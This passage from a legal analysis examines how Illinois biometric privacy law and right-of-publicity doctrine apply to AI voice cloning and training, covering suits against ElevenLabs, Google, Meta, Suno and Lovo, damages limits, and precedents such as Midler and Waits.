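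The podcast host's position would be weaker if she had uploaded the episode to YouTube herself, because she would have accepted YouTube's terms. Google could argue that those terms gave it permission to train, though her guest accepted no terms. The host could reply that BIPA requires notice of a specific purpose and length of time, which broad terms rarely give. The plaintiffs make this objection even to the terms that ElevenLabs' own users accept. They add that ElevenLabs trains on free users' recordings unless those users change a setting, whereas BIPA requires a release first.

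### Could a developer obey the rule?

The plaintiffs believe that ElevenLabs trained on hundreds of thousands of speakers. If the number is 500,000, and finding each person's address and sending a form takes ten minutes of staff time, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 42 people working for a year. A company worth about $11 billion could afford that.

People who cannot be found or don't reply pose a harder problem. If a podcast has five guests and one doesn't answer, the developer has to drop the whole episode or cut out that guest's speech. Software can do the cutting, but it usually uses speaker embeddings. Under a broad reading of "voiceprint", the developer would then have collected the missing guest's voiceprint in the process of removing their speech. To avoid that risk, it would have to rely on published names and human editors, or discard the episode.

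A developer could instead pay people to record speech and sign a release in the same sitting. Loevy & Loevy estimates that professional audiobook narration costs $250 to $400 per finished hour. At that rate, five million hours, the scale on which Alibaba's Qwen team trained its voice models, would cost $1.25 billion to $2 billion, more than the roughly $850 million ElevenLabs has raised since it began. Ordinary speakers reading into their phones would charge far less than professional narrators, and publishers might license existing recordings cheaply if the narrators agreed. A developer could also train on less speech, although it is unclear how much that would reduce quality.

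The plaintiffs answer that the companies already know how to get consent. Ross Kimbarovsky, a lawyer at Loevy & Loevy, told reporters that the companies know "exactly how to build consent systems that comply with BIPA". His firm's best example is Google, which requires anyone who orders a custom synthetic voice to supply a recording of the speaker saying that she owns the voice and consents to its use. Google also checks each project for adequate consent from the voice actor.

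This shows that Google recognises a speaker's interest in her voice, but it is weaker evidence about training. The custom-voice system deals with one person at a time, who is present and wants the product to work. Even there, a spoken statement would not satisfy BIPA without a written notice of how long Google will keep the data. ElevenLabs' licensed music model is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Its partners were Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent record labels, and Kobalt, a music publisher. They can license songs and recordings in bulk because they already represent the owners, but no organisation represents everyone who has spoken on a podcast.

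The plaintiffs cite the celebrity marketplace both as a model of proper consent and as one of the ways ElevenLabs profits from voiceprints, and these positions conflict. If selling speech in Caine's voice counts as profiting from his voiceprint, his agreement doesn't make the sale lawful, because section 15(c) has no exception for consent. Licensing can be the lawful alternative only if the court reads the ban on profiting narrowly, which would weaken the plaintiffs' own claim.

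The difficulty of getting consent probably won't excuse the developers by itself, since the Ninth Circuit rejected that excuse in *Zellmer*. The Chicago judges don't have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning about strangers in a photograph applies equally to strangers in a recording. On the plaintiffs' view, a developer that cannot get a release must not use the recording.

Google and Meta have so far argued mainly that there is no proof they used the plaintiffs' recordings. Google's motion to dismiss was still pending when Kaamel reviewed the case in late August 2026. Judge Steven Seeger is hearing both the Meta and ElevenLabs cases, so his ruling on Meta's motion should be a good indication of how the ElevenLabs suit will fare.

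### People who are users

A company can obtain consent much more easily when the people whose data it collects are its customers, although it can still make mistakes. Since October 2017, Amazon's Alexa assistant has had an optional feature called Voice ID, which recognises people by their voices. In *Gundersen v. Amazon*, a federal judge in Illinois has allowed 1.2 million Alexa users to sue Amazon over the feature as a single class (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2025, *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128*). The ruling means that the users' claims are similar enough to try together, not that Amazon broke the law.

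Amazon's defence was that customers gave informed consent when they set up Voice ID. At an earlier stage of the Alexa litigation, a judge called the matter a "close call" but let the claims go ahead, according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users’ BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*. The dispute is therefore about whether the set-up screens told people enough. Amazon could fix any defect by rewriting the screens, and it has account records to show who saw them. ElevenLabs has no such screen for Marin, so it could not fix a lack of consent in the same way.

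Under some other laws, accepting general terms of service is enough to show consent. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, claimed that Meta had broken an anti-hacking law by taking his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026, holding that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service. Anti-hacking laws generally forbid access without permission, so a broad permission can defeat a claim, whereas BIPA requires a specific notice and a release. Natalie Delgado's BIPA claim, which also concerns Messenger, can still go to trial.

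Some services process the voices of users and non-users together. Otter.ai sells a tool that joins online meetings and transcribes them. People in those meetings sued, alleging that the company does not get every participant's consent before it starts recording. In August 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims but let those about biometric voice data proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Otter could comply far more easily than a developer that trains on old podcasts, because everyone it needs to ask is on the call. It could show each participant a notice and wait for everyone to sign before recording.

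Face-editing services also receive pictures of both their users and other people. In October 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, brought a proposed BIPA class action in Illinois. They allege that it collects and stores biometric data from the photographs of their faces that they upload for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. SpaceXAI can ask the person who uploads a picture to sign a release, but it has no direct way to ask a friend who also appears in the picture.

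## Limits on Illinois claims: place, proof and damages

Suppose the podcast host sues a developer in Chicago for training on her episodes without a release. Before a judge considers whether training extracts voiceprints, the developer can argue that she chose the wrong court, that the Act doesn't apply where the processing took place, or that she can't show it used her recordings. Some of these arguments would only delay her suit, but the one about where the processing took place could end most suits over training.

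### Whether an Illinois court can hear the case

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. A company can be sued in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. Elsewhere, the plaintiff must show that the company deliberately directed its business at the state and that her claim is connected with that business.

Suno is a Delaware company with its headquarters in Massachusetts. To establish jurisdiction in Illinois, the musicians suing it in Chicago point out that Illinois residents use and pay for its song generator, and that its security contractor, Cloudflare, routes local traffic through servers in Chicago. They also allege that Suno collected Illinois residents' biometric data. Suno replies that a website open to the whole country targets no particular state and that Cloudflare chose the servers. It argues that if companies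 had to block Illinois visitors to avoid being sued there, any company with a website could be sued in any state.

In an earlier case that raised a similar question, Judge Wood held that the dating app Bumble could be sued in Illinois. Bumble had put up billboards in Chicago, hosted happy hours, sponsored a booth at the Lollapalooza festival and recruited ambassadors at local universities. Suno says the musicians allege nothing comparable about it.

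Uncharted Labs, Udio's owner, made the same objection in its *Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint for Lack of Personal Jurisdiction* (2026) and asked for a stay or a transfer if the objection failed. According to Moreno (2026), in *Udio Urges Illinois Court To Ax AI Music Copyright Suit*, the company argues that a nationally accessible website gives an Illinois court no authority over claims about how it developed its technology. This is a strong point against musicians whose recordings went into training, because they are complaining about how the company built the model, not about the song generation that Udio's Illinois subscribers pay for.

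A developer that wins on jurisdiction can usually still be sued in another state. Suno says that nothing would prevent the musicians from suing again in Massachusetts, where record labels and another group of independent artists already have cases against it. A federal judge there can apply Illinois law. But Suno also says that it develops and trains its model in Massachusetts, perhaps with some work in California or New York, so plaintiffs who sue there would have to explain why an Illinois statute governs work done in other states.

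### Where the processing took place

Illinois statutes apply only within Illinois unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, and BIPA contains no such provision. Plaintiffs must therefore show that the conduct they complain of "occurred primarily and substantially in Illinois". In May 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, applied that test to voiceprints.

The facts come from Judge Porter's opinion in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2026). People in Illinois called John Hancock, a Massachusetts financial company, about their retirement accounts. John Hancock routed the calls through an Amazon call-centre product with servers in Northern Virginia. Amazon sometimes asked Pindrop Security, a Georgia company, to check a caller's identity by voiceprint. The callers said nobody had asked for their consent.

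The callers sued Amazon in Illinois in 2019, and a federal judge there dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the only activity in the state was that they had used their phones there. They sued again in Delaware, where the judge at first dismissed the case on territorial grounds but let the consent claim against Amazon continue after they amended their complaint. Even after Amazon handed over 36,000 pages of documents, the callers could not show that anything important had happened in Illinois.

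On appeal, the plaintiffs argued that the judge should have looked at where the harmed people were. Porter thought the judge had been right to focus on the servers. No Amazon employee in Illinois had access to biometric data, and Amazon stored no voiceprints there.

The podcast host has a weaker case than the callers in *McGoveran*, who were at least speaking in Illinois while Amazon handled their voices. She recorded her episode in Chicago months or years before a developer downloaded it from a podcast platform and processed it in a data centre that could be anywhere. The journalists suing ElevenLabs define their class by where the recording took place, but the court decided *McGoveran* based on where the company acted.

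Cloning from a reference sample can raise the same problem. If a user in Chicago uploads a clip to a service that computes the speaker embedding in Virginia, the facts are nearly the same as in *McGoveran*. The Act applies more clearly to a stranger who runs an open model on his laptop in Chicago, because he does everything in Illinois.

The Third Circuit's rulings don't bind federal judges in Chicago, but the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings do, used the same test in *Svoboda v. Amazon.com* earlier in 2026. The best precedent for the host is *Patel v. Facebook*. The Ninth Circuit also asked where the conduct mainly occurred, but it let the users' class action proceed, reasoning that the legislature probably meant to protect people in Illinois even when some of the activity took place elsewhere.

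Her claim would be stronger with evidence that the developer did some of the work in Illinois. Meta, for example, has a data centre in DeKalb, Illinois, but she would need records showing that it processed the recordings there. Alleging such facts may get her past an early motion to dismiss, as it did for the *McGoveran* callers on their second attempt. But the claim will fail if the records show that the developer did everything elsewhere.

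### Terms that choose California law, and exempt companies

Many technology companies' terms of service select California law, which has no equivalent of BIPA's consent rule backed by fixed damages. Facebook relied on such a clause in the litigation that led to *Patel*. In 2016 Judge James Donato refused to apply it because it would have deprived Illinois users of a protection their state considered fundamental, and because Illinois had a greater interest in the dispute than California.

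Other trial judges are free to disagree with him, but under his reasoning even someone who accepted the terms could defeat a defence based on the clause. The clause doesn't bind people like Marin, who accepted no terms, but a host who uploaded her own episodes to YouTube would have to contest it in court.

An exemption for financial companies could do much more damage to claims. BIPA doesn't apply to financial institutions, or their affiliates, that are subject to the privacy rules in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal banking law. Pindrop is a technology company, but Porter held that it qualified. The Federal Reserve classes checking the identity of people who make transactions as closely related to banking, and Pindrop did that for John Hancock's customers. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit also found a voice-ID contractor for a financial planning business exempt from BIPA, according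 to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026).

Meta wants to take the exemption further. In a suit over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI, it claims to be exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The dispute may depend on whether the exemption's words about federal privacy rules describe the financial institution or its affiliate. If they describe the institution, having a regulated subsidiary could be enough to exempt Meta. Otherwise, Meta itself would have to be subject to those rules. The first reading could let a large developer escape BIPA altogether by owning a payments business, which seems an odd result for a law about biometric data.

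### Showing that the developer used the recording

Tyrone Brantley's suit over the Lensa app failed partly because he could not connect himself to the training data. He had not added pictures to the LAION-5B image collection himself, but he argued that his use of social media and other websites made it "virtually certain" that the collection included him. Inside Class Actions explains that Judge Jorge Alonso rejected this argument because Brantley had alleged that LAION-5B contained images from almost every website, but not that it contained most of the photographs on those sites, or any of his own. His allegations were consistent with the use of his pictures but did not make it plausible.

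Plaintiffs in later cases try to close that gap in different ways. The musicians allege that Suno collected all music publicly available online. If so, the training set includes every song on the open web, and no plaintiff has to identify a particular file. Marin and the other plaintiffs against ElevenLabs rely on how well their recordings suit a voice model. That supports a stronger inference than Brantley's about a collection of billions of images.

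Suno argues that the Illinois court lacks jurisdiction because the company is alleged to have collected all available music, and so did not single out Illinois artists. A plaintiff who makes her complaint more specific about what a developer took may therefore weaken her argument for jurisdiction.

Plaintiffs sometimes have better evidence. The published LAION-5B dataset listed the web addresses of its images, so a person could look for her own. Without such a list, a plaintiff might rely on a leaked file, or on a stock voice that sounds like her, as the two actors did in *Vacker*. A dismissal for lack of standing doesn't decide whether the developer broke the law, so a plaintiff who later finds such evidence can sue again if the filing deadline hasn't passed.

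Most people will never find proof that a developer used recordings of their voice. Even if Marin proves that ElevenLabs used her broadcasts, the hundreds of thousands of others she wants to represent need some way to show that they belong in the class. That may be impossible if a developer has deleted its records of where each clip came from.

### Who controls the data

BIPA's duties fall on companies that possess or collect biometric data. In August 2026, in a case about the Gallery app on Samsung phones, the Seventh Circuit held that possessing and collecting both require some control over the data. The app measures the faces in a user's photographs, turns the measurements into templates and groups pictures of the same person. The plaintiffs alleged that users could not switch this off and that Samsung controlled how the software stored the templates.

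In FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, the judges affirmed the dismissal of the suit because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the templates ever left their phones or that Samsung could read, change or use them. Users could back up photographs to Samsung's cloud, but the judges would not assume that the backups included the templates. They compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism device that projects a subject's image onto paper for an artist to trace. The manufacturer doesn't possess the portfolio of faces an artist may make with the device.

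This reasoning protects developers that publish cloning models. When the stranger runs Zyphra's model on his own computer, he, rather than Zyphra, collects the host's voice data. A phone maker that included a cloning app would be in a similar position if the samples and embeddings stayed on the phone. Better drafting can't overcome this limit, because the company doesn't have the data.

Apple has had less success. On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, of the federal court for southern Illinois, refused to end a class action over its Photos app, which also groups pictures by face. Nobody disputes that Apple gave no written notice, obtained no written consent and published no retention policy for the feature. Apple argued that it neither collected nor possessed biometric data. According to Swift (2026), in *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*,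 its lawyers told Rosenstengel that the data for grouping faces is fully encrypted once it leaves the user's device.

Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that Rosenstengel rejected the encryption argument because Apple can lock, move or delete the data it syncs to its own servers, and so controls that data even if it can't read it. She left for trial whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices, and whether a faceprint is a scan of face geometry that could identify someone. She dismissed the claims that rested only on cropped photographs.

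The two rulings are compatible because they concern different evidence. Samsung's customers could only guess that their templates had reached its servers, whereas Apple syncs faceprints to its servers. A cloning service that computes embeddings on its own servers is much closer to Apple's situation, as is a developer that computes them while preparing training data.

The Apple ruling might also affect the argument over model weights. The host would first have to prove that the weights contain her voiceprint. If she did, the developer could argue that it has no way to extract her voice from them. Under Rosenstengel's reasoning that wouldn't be enough, because the developer can still copy or delete the weights.

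The Samsung opinion is also a warning to plaintiffs in training suits. The judges accepted that technology companies know far more about their software than customers do, but they still expected the customers to plead plausible facts, and noted how much patents and other public documents reveal. Loevy & Loevy's use of Google's research papers is the kind of research they had in mind, though it is harder to do against a company that publishes little.

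### Copyright

Federal copyright law can override the musicians' Illinois claims only if those claims concern a kind of work that copyright covers, such as a sound recording, and assert a right equivalent to one that copyright grants. A claim usually survives if it requires proof of an additional element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

On that test, a carefully framed consent claim should survive. BIPA penalises a company for extracting a voiceprint without notice and a release, and copyright gives a singer no right to stop anyone from measuring her voice. The Seventh Circuit drew a similar line in *Toney v. L'Oreal* (2005), where a model sued over the continued use of her photograph on hair-product packaging. The court let her Illinois publicity claim proceed because it concerned her identity, which copyright doesn't protect, even though copyright protected the photograph.

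The musicians have made their biometric claims more vulnerable to a defence based on copyright. According to Suno, they list "recorded music or distinctive vocal tags" among their biometric identifiers. A vocal tag is a short spoken signature that a producer adds to a track. Copyright clearly covers recorded music, which is not on BIPA's list of biometric identifiers. Suno also describes the biometric claims as a variation on the Massachusetts artists' complaint about the same training. It uses the overlap to argue that the Chicago case duplicates an earlier one, but the overlap would also support a copyright defence.

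A plaintiff can avoid most of the risk that a court will treat the claim as a copyright dispute by suing over the speaker embedding and leaving the copying of the song to a separate copyright claim. The claim that a company profits from voiceprints is more vulnerable to this, because a complaint about revenue from a model trained on recordings closely resembles a complaint about exploiting the recordings. The journalists' suits, which include no copyright claims, are harder to recast as copyright disputes.

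The separation also works against developers. Suno intends to argue in the copyright cases that training on songs is fair use, an exception to copyright. Winning that argument would not excuse a failure to obtain a release under Illinois law.

### What a successful claim is worth

BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the plaintiff's actual losses if they are greater. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the Act every time it scans someone without consent. If that rule had remained, a developer that negligently computed embeddings from 50 clips of each of 100,000 speakers could have faced claims for $5 billion.

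The Illinois legislature changed the rule in August 2024 so that a company that repeatedly obtains the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation (Inside Privacy, *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The amendment entitles that person to "at most, one recovery" (quoted in Reed Smith, *Seventh Circuit Confirms Retroactive Application of BIPA’s 2024 Amendment*, 2026).

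In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the 2024 amendment to cases already pending when it passed. Illinois courts apply changes in remedies to existing cases, but generally not changes in substantive rights and duties. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes the judges' reasoning that the legislature had changed the section on damages but not the one on companies' duties. The suits over voice models were all filed after the amendment, so it applies to them regardless of this ruling.

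For a class of 100,000 people, the maximum damages depend on the company's state of mind and on whether each person can recover separately for each duty breached. The plaintiffs accuse ElevenLabs of breaching five duties.

| Basis of recovery | Negligent, $1,000 | Intentional or reckless, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One recovery per person | $100 million | $500 million |
| One recovery per person for each of five duties | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

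The largest figure is about three times the total ElevenLabs has raised from investors. The plaintiffs can argue for separate recoveries because the amendment limits repeated breaches of the same duty and doesn't expressly merge breaches of different ones. The company can reply that the legislature meant to stop people from multiplying damages for a single wrong. The host might also argue that training on her podcast and cloning her from an uploaded clip are different methods of collection, which would allow two recoveries under the consent rule alone.

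She may not get the full amount even once. The Seventh Circuit remarked that the words "at most" suggest that plaintiffs might not be entitled to the whole fixed sum, and Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* predicts that defendants will use this remark in settlement talks. To get $5,000, she must also show recklessness. Google's consent checks for custom voices would help her show this, but Google could answer that the law on training was unsettled.

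Large classes can still expose companies to billions of dollars in damages. Judge Rosenstengel certified three classes against Apple in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs estimated that the classes might include up to 6.5 million people, and Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) uses that estimate to calculate potential damages of $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion. The total may be lower now that Rosenstengel has removed one of the classes.

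Someone suing alone has much less leverage. Five recoveries at the highest rate total $25,000, below the $75,000 minimum for ordinary federal suits between citizens of different states. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026) therefore warns that federal courts may have to reconsider whether they can hear some pending cases. An individual could still sue in Illinois state court and, if successful, ask for lawyers' fees under the Act.

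The fixed sum also does not depend on how much of a person's speech a developer used. A guest who spoke for an hour on one podcast could receive $1,000, more than the $250 to $400 that professional narration of that length costs. If Lindsey Dorcus's 200 audiobooks average eight hours each, recording them again at the same rates would cost $400,000 to $640,000, yet a developer that used them all might owe her the same $1,000.

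## The right of publicity in voice cases

If someone publishes speech in the podcast host's cloned voice, she may have a right of publicity claim, which doesn't depend on BIPA. The claim concerns the use of her identity, so she need not prove that anyone computed a voiceprint in Illinois or that a developer trained on her episodes. She has to show that listeners would recognise the voice as hers and that someone exploited it without her permission. American judges worked out most of the rules when copying a voice meant hiring an impersonator.

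### Two singers who refused to advertise

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making 19 television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, each with a popular song of the seventies, and it wanted the original singers. According to Judge Noonan's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the agency called Bette Midler's manager, who turned it down on learning that the song was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backup singer for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends thought the singer in the commercial was Midler.

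The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture, and the trial judge found no rule against imitating a voice. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Noonan wrote that a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face, and asked why the agency had gone to such trouble to imitate Midler's if it had no value. His narrow ruling held that a seller commits a wrong under California law when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury awarded Midler $400,000 in 1989, and the US Supreme Court left the award in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

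Midler won under common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. California also has a publicity statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, which bars businesses from using a person's "voice" without consent. Noonan held that the statute did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. An AI clone involves no human imitator, so the host could argue that synthetic speech made from her recordings is her voice, and a defendant could reply that it is nobody's. If the defendant were right, the host would have only the common-law claim, which requires fame and deliberate imitation.

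The second case began three months after the *Midler* ruling. Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, based a Doritos radio commercial on "Step Right Up", a 1976 song in which Tom Waits makes fun of salesmen. Waits refused on principle to do commercials and had said so in interviews. According to Judge Boochever's opinion in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the agency auditioned gravelly-voiced singers until it found Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting his Waits imitation. The musical director warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. An executive asked a lawyer about the risk but mentioned only the "feeling" of the music. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's.

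Frito-Lay argued that it had copied Waits's style and not his voice. The Ninth Circuit agreed that anyone may use a style, but upheld the verdict because the trial judge had made the difference clear to the jury. People familiar with Waits's voice had to believe that he had sung the commercial, not just be reminded of him. The court also refused to limit the right to superstars. A singer's voice could qualify if many people over a fairly large area knew it, and lesser fame would only lower the damages.

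The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for his distress and $75,000 for harm to his reputation and future earnings. It added $2 million in punitive damages because the companies had knowingly taken the risk. The Ninth Circuit threw out another $100,000 for false endorsement because it duplicated the other damages. Under BIPA, by contrast, Waits and an unknown podcast guest could each receive the same fixed sum.

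### Lehrman v. Lovo

In July 2025 a federal judge in New York, J. Paul Oetken, had to apply these ideas to AI voice clones of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, professional voice actors who were not stars. Lovo sells text-to-speech software called Genny. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), people who later proved to be Lovo employees hired both actors in 2019 and 2020 through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace.

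The actors had asked what the recordings were for, and *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes the clients' answers. Lehrman's client said his recordings were for "research purposes only" and would not be used for anything else. Sage's client said hers were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use, and would "not require rights of any sort". Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400.

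Lehrman and Sage later listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had played Sage's original recording beside the clone in a pitch to investors, then posted the pitch on YouTube. The actors brought 16 claims. Lovo asked Judge Oetken to dismiss them, so he had to assume the allegations were true and decide which claims could proceed.

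The trademark claims failed. Waits had been able to sue for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because the Doritos commercial implied that he endorsed the product, whereas Lovo was selling the voices themselves. Oetken held that a voice can count as a trademark only when it identifies a product's source or endorser. He worried that a broader rule would let Lehrman or Sage sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. Their false advertising claim failed partly because Lovo openly marketed the voices as clones.

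Most of the copyright claims failed too. Copyright in a sound recording covers only the particular sounds on it, so a clone that reads a new script in Lehrman's voice copies nothing that copyright protects. Sage can pursue a claim over the investor pitch because Lovo used her actual recording there. Oetken also dismissed the claim that training the model infringed copyright, but only because the actors hadn't explained how training works. He allowed them to try again, as Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami note in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*.

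The publicity claims survived. Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. According to Law360, Lovo argued early on that the actors could not plausibly show the voices were theirs rather than synthetic. Oetken noted that Lovo itself called its clones "practically indistinguishable" from the real voice. Lovo's use of invented names was no defense either, because if it were, anyone could escape the law by renaming a stolen voice.

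Lovo also argued that New York's 2021 statute on digital replicas of dead performers implied that the older law did not cover replicas of the living. Oetken thought the older law more likely did cover them, since New York courts had already applied it to visual replicas of living people. Lovo further argued that the actors had missed the one-year deadline for suing. Oetken replied that a model trained on the actors' voices arguably reproduces them each time it generates a clip, which can restart the one-year period. On that reasoning, a service could face claims for as long as it offers the clone.

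The part of the ruling on the sale of the clones is less secure than the rest. The actors want compensation for that sale, but the clearest breaches were Lovo's tutorials, promotional articles and investor pitch. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* doubts that New York cases treat the product itself as a use "for trade". If courts agreed, a company could sell a clone without promoting it and owe the person cloned nothing under these sections.

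Oetken also allowed a consumer-protection claim. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in everything they made, although the subscribers could also be liable under sections 50 and 51. He accepted that the promise could have caused the actors to lose work, because customers would have had less reason to choose Lovo if they had known the clones were legally risky.

The contract claim is the simplest. Lovo argued in effect that a few chat messages under pseudonyms were not a binding agreement, but Oetken thought they could be, because the messages settled the price, the work and the permitted use. This claim depends on the actors having dealt with Lovo, so the podcast host could not use it against a stranger who copied 20 seconds of her show.

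The actors may never collect much, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and sells its assets. Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, shortly before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Voices that come with the product

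Lovo had dealt directly with its subjects, but ElevenLabs had no such dealings with the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, who sued it in Delaware over its default voices "Bella" and "Adam" (*Vacker v. Eleven Labs*). Under Judge Oetken's reasoning in the Lovo case, the invented names would not have been a defence. The parties settled, so no judge decided whether listeners would recognise the narrators.

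A pending case raises the question of proof more sharply. David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, the news programme of the US public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In January 2026 he sued Google over NotebookLM, a research tool that can turn a user's documents into a conversation between two AI podcast hosts. His complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), alleges that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that a media observer had remarked on the likeness.

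Greene believes that Google trained on his broadcasts, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the complaint offers no proof. It cites an unnamed forensic firm that was 53% to 60% confident that the voice was trained on his recordings, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Even if that figure is a probability, it only slightly exceeds the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor.

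Google first argued that the case was a copyright dispute and belonged in federal court. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He held that Greene was complaining about NotebookLM's output, a voice that sounds like his, and that the alleged copying was only a means of producing it. A recording fixes one performance, but no recording contains the whole of a voice, so copyright doesn't cover the voice itself. Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer replied that the ruling was about imitation in general.

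The judge's order also shows how plaintiffs can avoid a conflict with copyright law. Greene's unfair-competition claim would have conflicted with that law if he had based it on the copying of his programmes, so a host in his position would do better to base the claim on the cloned voice alone. In October the state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that the alleged facts would not amount to a valid claim even if true, and Google now has to answer the suit (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

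Greene might not need to prove training. If Google told its actor to sound like him, the case closely resembles *Midler*. If the actor naturally sounds like him, Greene probably has no claim, even if many listeners confuse the two. He therefore needs Google's casting notes at least as much as its training data. His claim under section 3344 is weaker if there was an actor because, under Noonan's reading of the statute, the voice would be the actor's. California's state courts could read it differently.

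### Berlin and Tokyo

Courts outside the United States have reached similar results under their own laws. In August 2025 a Berlin regional court ruled for Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had used an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two political videos that also promoted his online shop. The judges held that the general right of personality in German law protects a person's voice, and that imitating it with AI is no different from hiring an impersonator. They ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000, or €2,000 for each video, as the licence fee Lehmann could have charged.

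The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice lawfully from a software provider, but this did not excuse him, because the provider could not give a permission that Lehmann had never given. Lovo's subscribers could be in the same position. A user who pays for a stock voice usually cannot check whether the speaker agreed to its use, yet may be the first person the speaker finds.

In September 2026 the Tokyo District Court stated that publicity rights also cover voices. Japanese courts had previously recognised these rights only for names and portraits. The anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued TikTok's operator over more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. *Your voice is not a genre* (Tokyo Ticker, 2026) explains that he lost because the videos were already gone, leaving nothing to remove. The court did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights, but its general remarks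 may influence later Japanese cases.

### The digital-replica statutes

Since 2021, several US states have passed laws written to address computer-generated copies. They differ mainly in whom they protect and what the person who publishes a copy must know.

| Statute | Whom it protects | What it forbids without consent |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f (2021) | Dead performers | Certain uses of a digital replica in scripted works or musical performances |
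| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (in force since July 2024) | Anyone, with rights that continue after death | Making a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it |
| Illinois Right of Publicity Act, as amended (in force since January 2025) | Any individual | Distributing a recording or video, knowing that it contains an unauthorised digital replica |
| California Civil Code, section 3344.1, as amended (in force since January 2025) | Dead personalities | Using a digital replica in a film, programme or sound recording |

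Tennessee's law addresses the difficulty in *Midler*. It defines "voice" to include both a person's actual voice and a simulation of it, if listeners can readily identify the sound and attribute it to that person. A defendant in Tennessee could not argue that the voice belonged to an imitator such as Hedwig or to a machine. The Act also covers some makers of cloning tools, as would the NO FAKES bill in the US Congress.

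Illinois defines a digital replica as a newly created electronic representation, in a work in which the person did not actually perform, that a reasonable person would believe is that particular individual's voice or likeness. For the Chicago host, BIPA may apply when the stranger's software computes an embedding of her voice, and the amended publicity act may apply when he posts the clip. The publicity claim doesn't require her to know which software he used, because the definition depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

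The knowledge requirements are a weakness because a radio station that buys an advertisement in good faith may not know that the voice is a clone or that the speaker did not agree. If the host tells the station, it will find it hard to claim ignorance, but by then the advertisement will have aired.

### Recognition, coincidence and blending

All these rules depend on whether people recognise the subject, and clones vary in quality. About a quarter of Tang and Groh's clones failed with listeners who mostly didn't know the speakers. The law would probably still cover some of those clones, because the jury in *Waits* had to consider people who knew Tom Waits's voice.

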